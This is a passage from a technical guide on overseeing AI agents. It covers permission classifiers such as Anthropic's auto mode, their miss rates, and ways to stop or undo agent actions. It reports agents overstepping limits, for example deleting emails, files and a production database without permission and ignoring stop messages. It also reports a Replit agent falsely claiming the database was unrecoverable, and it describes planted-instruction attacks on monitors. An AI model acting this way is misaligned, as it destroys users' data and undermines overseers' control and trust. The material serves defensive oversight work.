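2. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project directory.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt.
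4. If the filter objects, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the verdict is still to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, without trying to get around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking a person. If nobody is there to ask, as in a scheduled script, it ends the run.

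In the "cancel my job" incident, the query for the list of jobs would probably pass the filter. The deletion would go on to the slower check, which should flag that the user never said which job to cancel. The agent would then have to ask the user which one.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting code or services without a reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix. Teams can add rules and exceptions and describe which systems are theirs. By default the classifier trusts only the current code repository, so a team that runs clusters would benefit from specifying which ones serve customers.

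Agents that delegate work to other agents need an extra check, because to a classifier that monitors only the second agent, the first agent's instructions look like a user's request. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still be compared with what the user said, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results return to the first agent.

Magentic-UI (2025), the web agent built by Mozannar and colleagues, has an earlier and more cautious design. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The harness asks the user before actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and runs those that never are, such as scrolling. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a model decides whether to ask. If the model flags an action, Magentic-UI asks the user for approval, whereas auto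 mode usually refuses the action without involving the operator. Magentic-UI's approach leaves the final decision with a person, but it depends on that person paying attention.

OpenAI has also deployed a reviewer, which *Auto-review* describes as a separate agent that replaces manual approval for actions outside Codex's sandbox. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may come to treat approval as an obstacle.

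### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. The harness removes the agent's own text and the output of its tools.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's text because that text could persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent about to delete a stranger's job might write that the job is clearly the user's, and a reviewing model could believe it as easily as a person could. The classifier also doesn't see tool output, because outsiders can plant instructions there. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the agent may obey, but the classifier sees only an attempt to send passwords, which the user didn't ask for. A separate scan checks tool output for planted instructions before the agent reads it, and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

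Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it read the agent's messages and the tool output as well, it did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Tests of Caper, which runs a command in an isolated workspace before approving it, gave more mixed results. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that 44.1% of dangerous tasks ended in harm when the reviewer read only the command, compared with 17.6% when it read the whole dialogue. But when the reviewer had the command and a report of what it had done, adding the dialogue seemed to increase harm, from 1.0% of tasks to 7.8%. That is one task against eight, out of 102, so the difference is suggestive at best, though it fits Anthropic's view that a reviewer can read too much. Auto mode's classifier,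 however, sees neither the whole dialogue nor a report of what the command did.

In the storage example, the classifier would receive the agent's queries about the claims, the pods and perhaps the scheduled jobs, but not the results. It could therefore detect whether the agent had checked the scheduled jobs, but not that one of them uses `usage-history`. If the operator typed "delete the 12 unused claims", the classifier would probably let the deletion run, because the command matched a clear instruction. A classifier of this kind checks whether the operator asked for an action and cannot judge whether the request was right.

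### Anthropic's own figures

When it described the design in March 2026, Anthropic reported how the classifier did on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the filter has stopped. Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter stops about 850, and the slower check releases all but about 40. In exchange for fewer interruptions to legitimate work, it also releases roughly five of the 52 overreaching actions.

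Auto mode's false refusal rate of 0.4% is very low. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Auto mode would block about five legitimate actions for each dangerous one it caught, compared with about 185 for the volunteers who saw short descriptions in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Auto mode's mistaken blocks are also less disruptive, because the agent usually tries another way.

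The 17% is much less certain. It represents nine missed actions out of 52, and the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the filter and to choose what the classifier reads. Both facts probably make the miss rate lower than it would be on new cases.

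In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but too readily treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent overwrites the branch's history. The action is related to the request, but the user never agreed to anything so drastic. The classifier could make the same mistake with "free storage in staging". Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

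### A test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this weakness. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of operations work. In each, the user's aim was clear, but the request could leave open which objects the agent should act on, how far it should go, or how risky the setting was. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and they compared each with a fixed record of what the user had authorised.

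Auto mode missed 81.0% of the overreaching actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all actions took a form that it doesn't send to the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it was given. Auto mode did worst when the task was cleaning up old build artifacts, the task most like the storage example, where it missed 92.9% of the overreaching actions.

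The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions it reviewed, about the same rate as for overreaching ones. The published percentages correspond to 22 blocks among 69 legitimate actions and 27 among 91 overreaching ones. On these requests, the operator could learn almost nothing from the classifier's verdict about whether an action was authorised.

Ji, Li and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to different workloads and see no contradiction, which seems right. Anthropic's 52 actions arose in ordinary work, and each was noticeable enough that somebody objected. The 128 requests deliberately left out information that a reviewer needs. If a user says "the old one" and three objects are old, neither the agent nor the classifier can tell which one the user meant. The 81% figure is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary work, though it does show that vague requests are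 risky.

Vague requests also make the agents themselves overreach more. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when nobody reviews them. It used 69 operations tasks, each in 32 versions that ranged from fully explicit to very vague. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across the versions of a task. Across five combinations of agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. Unclear targets were the main cause of actions on the wrong object. Saying that the system was shared or in production hardly made the agents hold back. Vague requests therefore cause more overreach and also make the classifier less able to catch it. Operators can avoid much of this by naming the objects they want the agent to act on.

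The April test is now several versions old, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects. In October, Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which a naive approach to a reasonable-looking request does harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for the same model without approval. On the tasks where a tool secretly destroyed a file, auto mode reduced harm from 71.6% to 62.7%. These tests used an open-weight model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they measure auto mode's rules and structure more than the product that customers use. When Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced the built-in classifier with Caper and kept both models, harm fell to 10.0% overall and 6.9% on the file-destruction tasks, so much of what the built-in classifier misses seems to be due to information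 it isn't given.

### What a person adds

The study of 1,053 testers, each of whom saw one planted dangerous command, also makes it possible to work out what happens if a person and a classifier both review. Anthropic ran auto mode on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, and people refused 143. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved and that people refused 6 that auto mode allowed, which fixes the rest of the table:

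| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands (11.0%). If either auto mode or the person could stop a command, 110 (10.4%) would still have got through.

If people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, we would expect people to have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused only 6. A shortfall that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so people and the classifier evidently tended to miss the same commands. Some of these commands may have looked harmless to any reader.

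For the hypothetical $50,000 production deletion, the classifier would lower the expected loss from $50 to about $5.50 per request. Asking a person who reviewed like the testers would then save another 28 cents but take 83 cents' worth of time. Without the classifier, asking the same person would be worth $6.80. With it, the loss from a deletion would have to reach about $146,000 before asking the person paid for itself.

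That calculation depends heavily on who reviews. An engineer who knows the system and catches half of what the classifier lets through would save $2.75 per request, more than three times the cost. Asking a person is therefore still worthwhile if they have something the classifier lacks, such as knowledge of the cluster or better evidence, but another quick reading of the same command adds very little.

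Even the small gain of six commands may be an overestimate, because the testers didn't know that a model was reviewing the same commands. Operators who know that a classifier has already passed every request may well relax, and in Yan's experiment, people reviewing requests that a model had filtered were no stricter than the others.

Letting a person overrule the classifier's blocks could do much more damage. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, so if each block had instead produced an ordinary approval request, a total of 910 dangerous commands would have run. Requests that stated the classifier's objection would presumably lead to fewer approvals, though nobody asked the testers to judge one. As auto mode's last step, the harness asks a person to decide after repeated blocks. By then the agent has probably been trying to do something it shouldn't, so the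 operator should see the reasons for the earlier blocks before deciding.

### Harm in real sessions

To see whether auto mode prevents harm in daily use, which planted commands can't show, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Auto mode's rate was also lower at every other level of severity.

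The direction is what one would expect from the other results, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret:

- The sessions were a selection. Anthropic looked only at flagged ones, so the percentages aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.
- The flagging may have worked differently in the two groups. If a blocked command helps to flag a session, the auto mode group would contain many sessions in which the block worked and nothing happened, and its percentage would fall for that reason alone.
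- Users chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People who kept manual approval may have done riskier work.
- All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic doesn't report how many there were.

A classifier is well placed to stop actions like those in one incident at Anthropic. In a long-running session, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods and queued deletions that would have taken down running training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person might have been away from the screen by then, or many requests into the session, but the classifier's catch rate in the tester study stayed flat however long the session lasted. The scale of the action was also visible in the commands. Deleting `usage-history` looks like any other deletion of one storage claim,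 so this incident is little evidence that the classifier would catch cases like that.

Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% over attacks that Anthropic had seen and ones it hadn't. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 planted-instruction scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This was mainly due to the models' own resistance to the attacks. Even with all permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

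### Can a model supply the user's intent?

Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that no classifier can replace people, however good it becomes, because a reviewing model has to compare an action with what the user wants, and the prompt seldom says enough about that. The prompt may not say which data a team still values, for example, and a more capable model can't recover information that nobody gave it. They add that a reviewing model is open to the same manipulation as the agent it reviews. When people write a rule or set a boundary, they state their intent directly, so no model has to infer it.

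They don't claim that people do this well now. They write that approval requests turn users into "OK-button machines" and that permissions tend to widen and never shrink. They propose asking people better questions at better moments. For example, a model could look for ambiguities before the task starts, while the user is still thinking about what to ask for, and could draft rules for the user to edit. They answer the objection that human review can't scale by pointing to browser makers, who faced the same problem with security warnings and improved matters by simplifying the warnings and showing fewer of them.

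The results on ambiguous requests support the point about missing information, as does Anthropic's finding that its classifier usually recognises the danger but misjudges whether the user consented. The evidence so far gives less support to the worry about manipulation, partly because auto mode hides from the classifier the tool output that an attacker would use to influence it.

Wang, Li and Tian also appeal to industry practice, but some of their findings are out of date. They surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found none that automatically checked actions against the user's request, and none that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Claude Code was one of the 21, and its auto mode, which compares commands with the user's messages, had been available as a preview since 24 March. OpenAI's reviewer also weighs the user's intent. It is therefore no longer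 true that no product checks actions against the user's request, or that none has adopted screening that adapts to risk. The survey's other counts may still hold, since they describe what products offer: 15 of the 21 could ask for approval during a task, 16 let users set boundaries, and 14 let users write rules. Claude Code still does all three. But an argument that vendors had independently converged on human approval is much weaker now that one of the largest has made model review the default.

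Anthropic's position is narrower than that default might suggest. It compares auto mode with how people usually handle approval requests, which is to approve nearly all of them or switch them off, and its evidence on that comparison is strong. In March it wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

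The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the testers who approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked were only reading the commands, not adding useful information about intent. A model reads commands faster and, on this evidence, better. People can contribute information that isn't in the commands, such as which cluster matters, which data somebody still needs, and how far a request was meant to go. An operator can give most of this information before the agent starts.

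According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a standing "ask" rule still sends requests to a person when auto mode is on. In the storage task, an operator could therefore let the classifier judge every action except the deletion of storage claims. Those requests would go to a person, with the list of claims and the evidence attached.

The operator may still not know about the monthly job. The job's owner does, but the owner isn't in the conversation, and neither the classifier nor the operator can infer the owner's intent from what is said there. The `cleanup=approved` admission policy would still protect the claim, because it leaves the decision to the owner.

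## Verifying, stopping and undoing after approval

Suppose the operator in the storage example takes `usage-history` off the list and approves the other 11 deletions. After the harness sends the requests, the operator has to find out what the requests did and be ready to stop the agent or undo its work.

### Checking the result without the agent

Agents sometimes report outcomes that no logged action supports, so the operator should read the cluster from a separate terminal, under their own account. Comparing lists of claims from before and after the change takes two commands:

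```
kubectl --context=test-eu get pvc -n staging --no-headers \
  -o custom-columns='UID:.metadata.uid,NAME:.metadata.name' | sort > after.txt
diff before.txt after.txt
```

The operator creates `before.txt` in the same way just before approving, and keeps it where the agent can't edit it. The comparison should show 11 missing lines, with the same names and UIDs as the approved list, and the other 29 claims should be unchanged. If a claim has the same name but a new UID, someone has recreated it, probably with an empty volume.

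The output of the delete command is weaker evidence, because kubectl prints "deleted" when the server accepts the request, but a claim that a pod is using stays "Terminating" until the pod stops. The operator also wanted to free up storage, so it's worth checking that the disks have gone from the cloud provider's list. Any newly "Pending" pod may be waiting for a claim that no longer exists.

An error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. The connection can drop after the server makes a change but before its reply arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this failure in 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription. Agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried made the same change twice in 53.3% of trials, which for a subscription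 means charging the customer twice.

Attaching a unique key to each request lets a server recognise a repeat. These keys prevented every duplicate in the three workflows whose services supported them, but the services in most of the other workflows ignored them. The main study used two small Llama models, so current agents may recover more often, although Sah and colleagues found the same gap in commercial models.

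After an unexplained error, the agent should next run a query instead of retrying. In the storage task, a retry is safe if each delete request includes the claim's UID.

### What a log entry should contain

Kubernetes can keep an audit log of which account sent each request, what it asked for and how the server replied. On clusters that a team runs itself, an administrator has to turn this on. The audit log doesn't record what the operator asked for or approved. The harness knows both, but it may not know what happened on the cluster afterwards. A useful entry combines the two:

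```yaml
time: 14:20:07
request: "Free storage in staging. Keep anything a team still needs."
agent_account: storage-cleanup-agent
action: delete PersistentVolumeClaim build-cache
target: cluster test-eu, namespace staging, UID <UID>
approval: <operator>, 14:18:40, hash of approved list <hash>
server_reply: accepted
effect: claim gone at 14:21:30 (read by operator's account)
recovery: volume retained until <date>
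```

The log should record the action that actually ran, with file names and variables replaced by their contents. It should also include refused and failed actions, since a series of refusals may show an agent looking for a way around a limit. It should leave out passwords and tokens, which could otherwise be stolen from it.

The agent should not be able to alter the audit log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the harness keeps this log outside all the stores that the agent reads and writes.

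### Three ways to stop an agent

An operator who sees something going wrong can send the agent a message, end its process or revoke its credentials, but none of these actions cancels work that the cluster has already accepted.

| What the operator does | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a message asking the agent to stop | Further commands, if the model reads the message and complies | The current command, and possibly everything after it |
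| Ends the agent's process | The model's further commands | Scripts running in the background or on other machines, and all work the cluster has accepted |
| Revokes the agent's credentials | New requests that use those credentials | Work the cluster has accepted, and requests that use other credentials |

Work that a system has already accepted can continue long after the agent is stopped. Queued Slurm jobs still start, pods the agent created keep running under their own accounts, and a scheduled job it set up runs again next month. The operator has to cancel each of these separately. Some work can't be cancelled. For example, once Kubernetes has marked a PersistentVolumeClaim for deletion, nobody can remove the mark.

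How much stopping the agent can save also depends on the command. Deleting 11 named claims takes 11 requests, so ending the process after the fourth saves the remaining seven. Deleting a namespace takes one request, and the cluster completes it whether or not the agent is still running.

One advantage of revoking credentials is that the operator doesn't need access to the agent's computer. If the cleanup agent gets its permissions from a role binding, any administrator can delete that binding from their own terminal, which blocks the agent's new requests, including those from forgotten background scripts. The command is worth preparing before the task starts.

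### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described an agent that she couldn't stop by sending it messages. She had asked OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The software condensed the long conversation so that the model could continue, and her instruction to wait was lost.

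Willison (2026) describes the screenshots Yue posted. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she had killed all the processes on the machine. The agent had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she stopped it.

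Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but it's a less obvious explanation for the failed stop messages, which Yue had only just sent. The messages may have waited in a queue while the agent finished its current work, or the model may have read them and continued. The screenshots don't show which happened. According to 3DTested, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they were right, the extra words in her messages may have prevented the one response that didn't depend on the model. An operator should learn a harness's exact stop command and test it during a harmless task.

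The agent apologised and said it had saved a "hard rule" to get explicit approval in future. That rule is no more enforceable than the instruction it had just lost. A harness that required approval before every deletion would still have required it after compaction.

### Why reaction time is not enough

A fast agent can do most of its damage before anyone reacts. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a September 2026 Reddit post, since deleted, in which a developer said Claude Code had removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it treated junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project.

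The loss before a stop takes effect is

**files lost = deletion rate × time to stop**

The deletion removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 files a second. An operator who took ten seconds to notice it, understand it and end the process would have lost about 4,700 files. One who took two seconds would still have lost more than 900.

Slowing the agent down can limit the damage it does before the operator stops it. At one deletion a second, an operator who takes ten seconds to react loses ten files, but a legitimate cleanup of 48,218 files would take more than 13 hours. A limit on the number of deletions is usually more practical. If the operator has approved 11 deletions, the twelfth should fail. The harness can't enforce this by counting the agent's commands, because one script can delete thousands of files, so the limit has to apply where the deletions happen. In the storage task,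 a role that permits deleting only the 11 claims it lists by name enforces the limit.

### What each kind of undo restores

| Method | What it restores | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| File checkpoint | Files on the agent's computer | Changes to the cluster or other services |
| Configuration rollback | Earlier settings or an earlier software version | Deleted or altered data |
| Soft deletion | The deleted object, during a holding period | Losses that people notice too late |
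| Snapshot | A volume's contents at one moment | Later changes, and everything if the snapshot is deleted too |
| Separate backup | Data, even after the volume and its snapshots are gone | Changes since the last backup |

**File checkpoints** are convenient but can undo only changes to files. OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs each file it creates, changes or deletes and can undo the last 50 operations. This log covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools. OpenDev also saves the project's files in a hidden repository at every step that modifies them, but this can't restore a deleted storage claim.

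Rewinding the conversation removes the record of a command from the chat but doesn't reverse what the command did, and the removed text may still influence later decisions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when the server running the model kept its working memory after a rollback, discarded text still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

Rolling back a configuration can appear to restore a deleted resource without recovering its data. If a team had deleted the `usage-history` volume claim and then reapplied its configuration file, Kubernetes would normally create a claim with the same name but an empty volume. The monthly job would start, find no earlier data and perhaps finish without an error.

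**Soft deletion and snapshots** protect data only if the agent can't also delete the protected copy. At PocketOS the newer backups seemed to vanish with the volume, and at DataTalks.Club the automated snapshots were deleted with the database. Local version control has the same weakness. The agent that deleted the 48,000 files also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that its history couldn't be recovered, and other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. At least one copy should be kept in a separate account whose credentials the agent has never had, and someone should occasionally restore from it to check that it works.

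### What undo cannot reverse

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone must have a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent doing the restoring must already have permission to write that state back.
- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might let the team verify what an agent did, but not stop or undo it. Backups can't undo a sent email, a leaked password or the publication of data. The team can replace a leaked password, but it can't take back a customer's address that someone has already seen. An outage can't be undone either, since restoring the service doesn't give users back the hours they lost.

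Undoing an agent's change can also erase work that people did after it. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a file. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased any edits a person had made after the agent's. Merging the versions kept later edits to separate paragraphs but left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its original state exactly, so comparing the two would not have revealed the loss.

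A harness can seldom determine from a tool's description whether the tool's actions are reversible. The Model Context Protocol lets developers mark tools as read-only or destructive, but these marks don't indicate how to reverse an action or how long that remains possible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools for reversibility, and their ratings differed from what the marks implied for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Their ratings are drafts, and a reviewer on their own team agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings, so the results mainly show how hard it is to judge reversibility from a tool's description.

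Undoing a change can also need as much supervision as making it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent trying to reverse its own error mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

### An agent runtime with built-in undo

Few agents can undo their effects on other systems, such as payments or deletions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that reversing these outside effects is even rarer.

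Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, built a system that attempts this for both local files and remote services. It works alongside an existing harness:

1. The agent runs its local commands in a sandbox. Planarian saves the sandbox's files and running processes at chosen points, copying only what has changed.
2. Requests to supported remote services go through a proxy, an intermediary program that records how to reverse each change. For a database, it saves the original rows in the same transaction that changes them.
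3. On a rollback, Planarian restores the local files and processes and carries out the recorded reversals on the remote service.
4. It then tells the agent which state it has returned to and what happened in earlier attempts, so that the agent doesn't rely on changes that no longer exist.

In system and database administration tasks, the recovery system added 1% to 3% to completion time, including a coordinated recovery for an agent that had changed a remote database. In one set of administration tasks, saving a state was ten times faster than making full copies of the files and processes. With so little added time, a team could reasonably leave the system on all the time.

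These figures measure the overhead of undo, not how often it restores the right state in ordinary use. The proxy also covers only operations that someone has set it up to reverse. Like Caper, it can restore the sandbox but not a remote volume that the agent destroys by running `kubectl` from inside the sandbox.

*Cordon* (2026) holds back the effects of an agent's actions until the system commits them. Cancelling these pending effects took a median of 4.17 milliseconds in 15 trials. Cancellation is fast because the effects have not happened yet, but it cannot undo an effect that has already reached a live system.

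### The Replit deletion

An operator who asks the agent whether recovery is possible may get a wrong answer. In July 2025, the coding agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

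According to Lemkin's posts from the time, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that Replit's rollback didn't support databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback did work. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said a rollback would reverse database changes. Lemkin got his data back because, as the engineer Vanlightly puts it, he went against the agent's advice.

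The agent had no obvious source of information about Replit's backups beyond the documentation. An operator should treat an agent's statement that data is gone as another unverified claim, and check the provider's documentation and ask its support staff before giving up. At DataTalks.Club, AWS found a snapshot that the owner couldn't see. A false statement that data can't be recovered is particularly harmful when the provider keeps deleted data for only a day or two, because an operator who believes it may miss the chance to recover the data.

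Replit's rollback also discarded every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. Anyone using such a feature should first save the log and a copy of the current state, or the rollback may destroy recent work and the evidence of what went wrong.

Afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025). Separating the databases is probably the most valuable change, since *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* traces the deletion to a configuration that let a development task write to production.

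### Deleting the 11 claims in stages

A staged deletion limits how much a mistake can destroy before someone notices it. For the storage task, it could go like this:

1. An administrator changes the reclaim policy of the 11 volumes from "Delete" to "Retain", so that the data survives, and reads the setting back.
2. The agent gets permission to delete one claim, `build-cache`, and deletes it. The operator compares the lists of claims, which should differ by one line.
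3. The administrator practises the recovery by connecting the retained volume to a new claim and opening a file on it, then deletes the new claim.
4. After a day without problems, the agent gets permission to delete the other ten claims by name.
5. The team waits until every scheduled job in staging has run at least once, which takes about a month.
6. The administrator deletes the 11 volumes and the disks behind them. Only this step frees the storage.

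The day's wait after `build-cache` tests the procedure, including the cluster name, the permissions and the recovery. It provides almost no evidence about whether anyone needs `old-search` or `reports-copy`. The month's wait tests that, because a program that needs a missing claim will fail while its data still exists. The agent can't shorten this wait because its role gives it no access to volumes.

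Waiting costs money. If the 11 volumes hold 50 gigabytes each and storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte a month (both invented figures), keeping them for a month costs $55. If there is a 1% chance that somebody will need one of them, keeping them is worth $55 if the loss would exceed $5,500. A team that is about to run out of space can't wait a month, but it could copy the data to cheaper storage before deleting it, or start by deleting caches it knows how to rebuild.

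If `usage-history` had stayed on the list by mistake, the monthly job's next pod would have been stuck in "Pending" because its claim was missing. If someone was watching for failed jobs, the administrator could then have reconnected the volume with its data intact and run the job a little late.
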